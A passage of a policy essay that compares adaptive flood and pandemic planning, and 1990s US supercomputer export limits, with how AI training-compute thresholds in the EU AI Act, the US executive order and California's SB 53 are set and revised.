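Pandemic planners have weeks to work with rather than decades. RAND's *Reopening Under Uncertainty* describes how many American states tied the reopening of schools and businesses to case counts, the share of tests that were positive, or hospital capacity. California's Blueprint for a Safer Economy, for example, used fixed thresholds to place each county in a tier.

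RAND's researchers simulated 78 strategies for the state. Some kept the same thresholds throughout, much like the Blueprint, while others changed them over time. The researchers tested the strategies in a wide range of futures that differed in how many people accepted vaccines, how well vaccines reduced transmission and how dangerous new variants were. They compared deaths, days under restrictions and lost income without combining these measures into a single score.

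They found that only plans that responded aggressively to initial outbreaks controlled the pandemic robustly. *Robust Decision Making in Health Policy* (2022), a RAND doctoral dissertation that includes the study, concludes that adaptive plans are better than non-adaptive ones. Lempert chaired the dissertation committee.

Adaptive plans do better partly because of how the comparison is set up. A fixed rule is an adaptive rule that never changes, so in a model where changing the rule has no downside, the best adaptive plan can't do worse than the best fixed one. In practice, a restaurant owner who has seen the threshold change three times may stop believing in it. The finding about early action is more useful because it also holds for fixed rules. As with the trigger on AI task length, officials have to act while cases are well below the critical level, because cases keep doubling while a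 restriction takes effect.

California dropped its tiers in June 2021, which left little time for a study from the same year to influence them. The evidence from this case is almost the opposite of that from the Thames, because the study carefully compared alternatives, though only in a model, and there is very little sign that it changed a decision.

### Has anyone ended up safer?

The first big deadline in the Thames plan is 2040. If London does not flood before then, the main reason will be walls built before 2012.

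In the Netherlands, 80 per cent of people had the basic level of flood protection in 2020, and the share is projected to reach 83 per cent by 2030, according to a summary of the Delta Programme for 2026. The goal is to reach everyone by 2050, so the pace would have to nearly triple after 2030. A second goal is to make the whole country resilient to climate change by 2050, and a gauge published by the programme puts progress at about 10 per cent, with a large margin of uncertainty. These figures don't show whether adaptive planning let politicians put off the work, because dikes are slow and expensive to build under any planning method and we can't observe how the country would have done with a different one.

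Even a good comparison of flooding in places with and without adaptive plans might show no difference, because severe floods are rare. Suppose that an estuary with an adaptive plan has defences that fail once in 1,000 years on average, and a similar estuary without one has defences that fail once in 500. Over 50 years, the first has a 5 per cent chance of flooding and the second has a 10 per cent chance. There is an 86 per cent chance that neither floods, in which case a researcher would find no difference between them. Researchers could learn more from things that happen often, such as whether each authority made its decisions on time and how much it later spent on correcting them. None of the evaluations described here makes that comparison.

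Lempert and colleagues might reply that this is the wrong test. They describe the methods as an aid to deliberation, meant to help people agree on what to do when they can't agree on the facts. On that view, a plan that several governments and thousands of landowners accept is already an achievement. The aim is reasonable, but showing that the methods achieve it also requires a comparison with people who worked through a similar dispute without them.

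### Who watches, who pays and who decides

Setting up a warning system is easier than keeping it running. Within five years of its first report, the Dutch group was short of time, money and readers. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) still treated the design of such a system as an open question when the group was already at work. Curran and colleagues warn that monitoring adds to a plan's cost, and that an adaptive plan can cost more than a fixed one if its triggers are never reached. They also point out that games help people who are new to the idea, and that a small council can start with pen and paper. That answers the worry about specialist software, but someone still has to do the monitoring for the next 50 years.

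Disputes about money begin when a plan moves from analysis to construction. The Environment Agency maintains only 12 per cent of the Thames estuary's fixed defences, or 39 per cent by length. In London, an 1879 law lets it repair a neglected wall and bill the owner. Elsewhere on the estuary, it has no express power to make owners do the work. Its partners complained that responsibilities were unclear, and the 2023 update was meant to settle who does what. In the Netherlands, the minister concedes in the letter that every package of measures helps the country as a whole but burdens some regions and industries more than others.

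A study of the Delta Programme, *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* (2017), separates technical signposts from political ones and finds that they need different people and different ways of learning. Hydrologists can measure the salt in a ditch, but officials have to ask bulb growers whether they would accept a change of crop, and the answer can change after an election.

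The same politics makes it tempting to put off hard choices, and flexible plans give ministers a respectable reason to do so. Sometimes waiting is right. If the Environment Agency had committed in 2012 to one of its two favoured barriers, it would have ruled out options that now look about as good. But keeping four options open leaves people near each possible site uncertain until 2040. Dutch planners have a similar problem, since the minister wrote in the letter that housebuilders and farmers need to know well in advance how much room the water system will take.

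Planners also currently have no way to ensure that future decision-makers follow a pathway plan, according to Curran and colleagues. They add that New Zealand's legislation does not support plans without specified actions and end points, which can make such plans hard to fund. The Thames and Dutch plans partly address the problem of commitment through scheduled reviews, which require officials to publish something every five or six years even if they would rather ignore an awkward indicator.

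### How far the comparison with AI holds

Curran and colleagues recommend adaptive pathways when there is one main uncertainty, it moves in a single direction, and each new action can be in place before conditions change too much for it to work. Sea-level rise fits these conditions well, but chip policy meets none of them.

| | Flood planning | Chip policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Sea rising 3.6 millimetres a year in the Thames estuary | Length of tasks AI can complete doubling every four months |
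| Records | Tide measurements since 1911 | A few years of benchmark scores, many of them already obsolete |
| Direction | Up, under every climate scenario | The American lead can shrink and grow again within weeks |
| Authority | A national agency or programme, with many local owners | Washington, allied governments, private companies and Beijing |
| Response to the plan | The sea ignores it | Buyers and rivals plan around it |

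The differences in the table are matters of degree. People respond to flood plans too, or at least their behaviour changes while planners wait. Homeowners in the Thames plan's area were not trying to make the defences fail, but between 2009 and 2021 the number of homes there grew by 17 per cent and their value by 61 per cent, so the same flood would now do much more damage.

Flood planners deal with noise mainly by waiting for more data. They can wait for a five-year average of Thames Barrier closures because the next barrier isn't due until 2070, but an AI indicator that doubles every four months would double 15 times in those five years. Officials watching AI would have to compare several independent indicators at once instead of waiting for one to stabilize. Flood planning's review cycles are also far too slow for AI. The second Dutch review began in mid-2023, according to *Delta Program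 Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, from the regional water authority HHNK, and took more than three years. A review of compute policy over the same period would have begun before the AI Diffusion Rule existed and ended after the government had stopped enforcing it.

The Dutch practice of testing fixed conditions instead of dated forecasts carries over more easily to AI compute policy. The estimate of how long the limit on rented chips would last also started from a fixed condition, a roughly tenfold fall in the compute required, and the dates were worked out afterwards. Analysts could also test hundredfold and thousandfold falls, though they would have to repeat the tests when rivals adapted.

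Responses that officials write in advance can be too small. The Colorado River states had agreed on the size of the first cuts years before the shortage, and those cuts took effect on time but fell well short of what was needed. A chip agency could make the same mistake by preparing a modest tightening of export licences when a much larger one is needed. It would need a second, larger measure ready, and a rule for quickly deciding whether the first had failed.

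A chip agency would also need to know how long its own responses take. The Thames planners learned after a decade that planning new walls takes two or three times as long as they had allowed, though the mistake did little harm. An agency that expected a response to take one year when it needed two might not find out until it was too late. It could find out sooner by running a timed drill in which staff draft the rule, clear it with other departments and train a few inspectors.

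## How adjustable computing thresholds have worked

US export controls on computers are a closer precedent for chip officials than the Thames. In the 1990s the United States required licences to export computers above a set performance level, and it kept raising the limit as ordinary machines caught up. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, followed the policy for years in a series of reports, most of them titled *Export Controls*. More recently, the US federal government, the European Union and California have each written a computing threshold into rules for AI developers, with some means of revising it.

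### Supercomputers in the 1990s

Officials measured a computer's performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), this figure describes a machine's theoretical raw speed, not how well it runs a particular program. In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers, much as the Biden administration later sorted them into three for AI chips.

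GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes four tiers of countries with different limits on computer exports. Exporters needed no licence for tier 1, which was mostly Western Europe and Japan. For tier 2, which included countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America, they needed a licence above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 had 50 members, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and its limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. Tier 4 countries such as Iran and Iraq could buy almost nothing.

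The double limit in tier 3 worked only if exporters knew who their customers were. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) recounts that in 1997 several American companies shipped computers without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user. Congress responded that November with a law requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before such sales. If the Defense, Energy or State Department objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The law also required the President to justify every increase in the limit with a report on the computers' availability abroad, all their significant military uses and how those uses would affect American security.

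| Date | Limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| Mid-2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| End of 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The last two values come from GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). Over six years the limit rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months on average, and most of the increase came after August 2000. Some increase was unavoidable because the industry expected a mass-market processor of 6,100 MTOPS by the autumn of 2000. Under the 1996 rules, that single chip would have been three times the limit for a military buyer in China.

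### A lower bound and an upper bound

The 1996 revision relied heavily on a Stanford study, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's *Building on the Basics* (1995), which offered a way to test a proposed threshold against two bounds. The lower bound is the performance that has become too widely available to control, and the upper bound is the performance that important military uses need. A threshold makes sense only between the two. One below the lower bound burdens ordinary trade without keeping that performance from anyone, while one above the upper bound lets foreign weapons designers buy what they need without a licence.

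In August 2000 the administration addressed the lower bound. Computer makers forecast that eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS would be widely on sale by early 2001, so the President set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000. The administration gave the upper bound much less attention. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce Departments, which Goodman and Wolcott also worked on, had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. GAO found that the President's report covered 22 of them. According to another 1998 count, 47 of the applications ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, exactly the range that the new limit released.

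For most of those uses, the lower bound had risen above the upper bound. No threshold can protect a program that needs 22,000 MTOPS once 26,000-MTOPS machines are on general sale. Officials must then either keep a control that no longer works or protect only the most demanding uses, and in either case they need another response to the uses the threshold no longer covers. GAO recommended that the Defense Department work out what countermeasures it needed, but the department disagreed that this was necessary.

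Both bounds are less certain than the arithmetic suggests. GAO concedes that a program run on a 25,000-MTOPS machine may not have needed one that powerful. The lower bound was disputed from the start. In 1998 testimony, GAO found that tier 3 countries could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and American manufacturers reported losing no sales to those suppliers. This suggests that the administration's 1996 decision to loosen the limit came too early. But even without foreign competition, officials may be unable to control American computers that are small, cheap and sold in the thousands.

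### Ordinary machines linked together

The licensing rules applied to single machines. By May 1999 a committee advising the Commerce Department had reported that people were linking readily available computers into clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the President set 15 months later. An exporter could ship every component of these clusters without a licence. One Indian facility on the American blacklist was advertising its own cluster design. Analysts at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security".

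MTOPS was also a poor way to compare clusters. It depended almost entirely on the processor's clock speed and left out memory and the connections between machines, which largely determine a cluster's performance. Experts meeting in 1997 found that even a single system's real performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two.

GAO's conclusion that the controls were ineffective may be slightly too strong. Officials at the Los Alamos laboratory said that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. A foreign laboratory with a cluster rated at 70,000 MTOPS therefore had less useful computing power than that. The controls probably still slowed the laboratory down and made more work for its staff, but they failed in their purpose of denying it the capability. The November 2026 limit on rented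 AI chips avoids the most obvious form of this mistake by counting the chips in linked data centres together.

The duty to justify each change did not produce the analysis that Congress wanted. When GAO proposed an expert panel in 2000, the Commerce and Defense Departments replied that they were already reviewing the matter but gave no evidence of this. GAO criticised the President's reasoning again in 2002. By 2006 the government had replaced MTOPS with a new unit, the weighted teraflop, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) still found the required report incomplete. According to GAO's follow-up to an earlier recommendation, the agencies had studied a few alternative measures and planned nothing further.

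GAO's *Export Controls* (May 2000) observed that the government had never clearly stated which security interests it was protecting at each level of performance. Nobody can find an upper bound without that information. The President's staff could always get chipmakers' forecasts of their next processors, so they kept revising the limit to match the lower bound alone.

### Thresholds for training AI

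The newer thresholds count the operations a developer uses to train a model. For most language models the total is roughly:

*Training operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked this formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and a more detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25.

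Regulators like training compute as a measure because it is available early. Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use, and training typically takes two to six months, so the regulator gets some warning. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) by Heim and Koessler, adds that outsiders can verify the figure. It defends the threshold only as a first filter for selecting models to examine more closely, because compute is an imperfect proxy for risk.

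In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and directed the Commerce Department to update the criteria regularly. The department had not changed that threshold when President Trump revoked the order 15 months later, in January 2025.

The order also covered computing clusters with a peak of 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that level at 16-bit precision takes about 100,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, but about 44,000 of the newer B200s. A fixed hardware threshold therefore applies to more owners as chips improve.

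The EU's AI Act sets its computing threshold at 10^25 operations. It presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold is among the most capable and may pose "systemic risk". The model's developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes two ways to correct for models that the threshold misclassifies. A developer can argue that its model is not among the most capable, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The Commission must also adjust the threshold when technology makes that necessary, and it can do so without a new law.

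The Commission does not appear to have used that power. In July 2025 France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and the Commission promised to brief member states that September, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In April 2026 *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to a change and that tens of models were about to cross the threshold. Fines became possible that August. The Act's panel of scientific advisers was appointed only in June 2026. Its November meeting covered topics including cyber risk and loss of control, but the threshold is not among those listed in the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

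California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, again sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to the National Law Review. An early version of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General update the definition of a large developer, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Legislators removed that power to meet opposition, according to a later Assembly analysis. The Department of Technology must assess the definitions every year and recommend changes, with its first report due by 1 January 2027, according to the California Legislature. Legislators must pass a bill for any change to take effect.

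Presidents changed the supercomputer limits at least seven times between 1993 and January 2002. The training thresholds have so far been repealed once and never revised. Part of the reason for the difference is probably that exporters in the 1990s lost sales for as long as an outdated limit stood, whereas a developer above the EU threshold can still sell its model.

### Why a fixed number goes out of date

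EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, three years ago. If the compute needed for a given capability has halved every year since, a capability that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would take an eighth as many today, or 1.25 × 10^24. A developer could now build an equally capable model and stay far below the threshold. Halving is a cautious assumption, since the lowest rate that Barnett reports is a threefold fall each year.

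That is a reason to lower the threshold, yet nearly everyone who wants to change the EU number wants to raise it. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 because they want to single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and the compute used for leading models has been growing four- to fivefold a year. The table shows how far the thresholds for the two aims diverge, using halving for the first and fourfold growth for the second.

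| Years after the threshold is set | Threshold that follows a fixed capability | Threshold that follows the frontier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^25 | 8 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 64 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 512 |

A regulator therefore can't judge whether 10^25 is too high or too low until she has decided what the threshold is for. If she fears that a model could help someone design a pathogen, the threshold should fall, because the danger depends on what the model can do and remains even when better models exist. If she mainly wants to examine capabilities that nobody has seen before, it should rise. Erben and colleagues favour the second aim partly because a regulator has limited staff. Their projections for the number of models above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000. They also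 argue that society adapts, so a capability that was alarming in 2023 may be manageable later, which is plausible for fraud but much less so for pathogens.

The Stanford test applies here too. For a dangerous capability, the threshold's upper bound is the compute needed to reach it, which falls as algorithms improve. The lower bound is the amount so common that no agency could supervise everyone who has it, which rises as chips get cheaper. Suppose the upper bound starts at 10^25 operations and halves every year, while the lower bound starts at 10^23 and doubles. The ratio between them shrinks fourfold a year, so they meet after about 3.3 years. From then on, no training threshold would work for that capability, and governments would have to rely on defences against its misuse. The starting values are invented, but the bounds will eventually meet if both trends continue.

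Developers can also improve results by using more compute when a model runs. For example, training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold. Running it takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 1,000-token answer uses 2 × 10^14. If the developer lets the model work through a problem for 100,000 tokens, the answer uses a hundred times as much compute and may be considerably better, but the training total stays the same. After 450 million such answers, the developer has used as much compute running the model as training it.

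The boundary between training and use is also blurring. Developers now train models on text generated by other models, and some update a model continuously instead of finishing it. Any definition of training compute gives developers a reason to move work outside it. Even when the definition is clear, estimates based on hardware and on parameters can differ by a factor of two, the same error that experts found in MTOPS. At current growth rates, a factor of two is only about half a year of progress at the frontier, so this error matters less than the choice of aim.

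### Three ways to revise a threshold

Governments can review a threshold on a schedule, link it to an index that moves automatically, or leave it to an official's discretion. The table adapts a comparison by Erben and colleagues.

| Method | Speed | Predictability | Openness to lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | No faster than the interval, and slower if legislators must approve the change | High between reviews | Concentrated before each review |
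| Automatic indexing | Immediate | High for a published formula, low if it follows the largest training run | Mostly while legislators write the formula |
| Official discretion | Days if the official wants to act, years if not | Low | Constant |

A threshold that is updated only at scheduled reviews has to remain suitable from one review to the next. If frontier training compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles in the six months between the reviews that Erben and colleagues suggest, and quadruples in California's yearly cycle. Developers can also time their training or disclosures around a known review date.

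One form of indexing would keep the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. The leading companies would then partly control the threshold, because they decide what to disclose. A company that kept a huge run secret would keep the threshold lower, so more of its smaller rivals would be regulated. The index would also not account for gains in efficiency.

In theory, discretion is the quickest way to change a threshold. The limit of 28,000 MTOPS took effect as soon as the President announced it. But the Commission has also had discretion, along with expert advice and pressure from governments, and has not changed its threshold. The 1990s changes also relied on forecasts from companies that wanted to sell the computers and so had an interest in a high figure, even if their forecasts were honest. Erben and colleagues nevertheless lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent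 expert body, mainly because its staff would build up knowledge that an occasional committee lacks.

A published formula that officials could override might do better than any one of these methods. If the EU threshold had risen fourfold a year from December 2023, it would have reached 10^26 in August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Erben and colleagues recommended that level the same year, although the match is weak evidence because they used similar growth figures. Companies would have known the threshold in advance, and officials would have had to publish their reasons for overriding it.

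The formula would fail if growth in training compute slowed. Suppose the threshold starts at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run and rises fourfold a year, while the largest run only doubles each year. After about 3.3 years, the threshold would exceed the compute used to train any model. Checking twice a year how many models the threshold still covers would reveal the problem well before then, but somebody would need the authority to suspend the increases.
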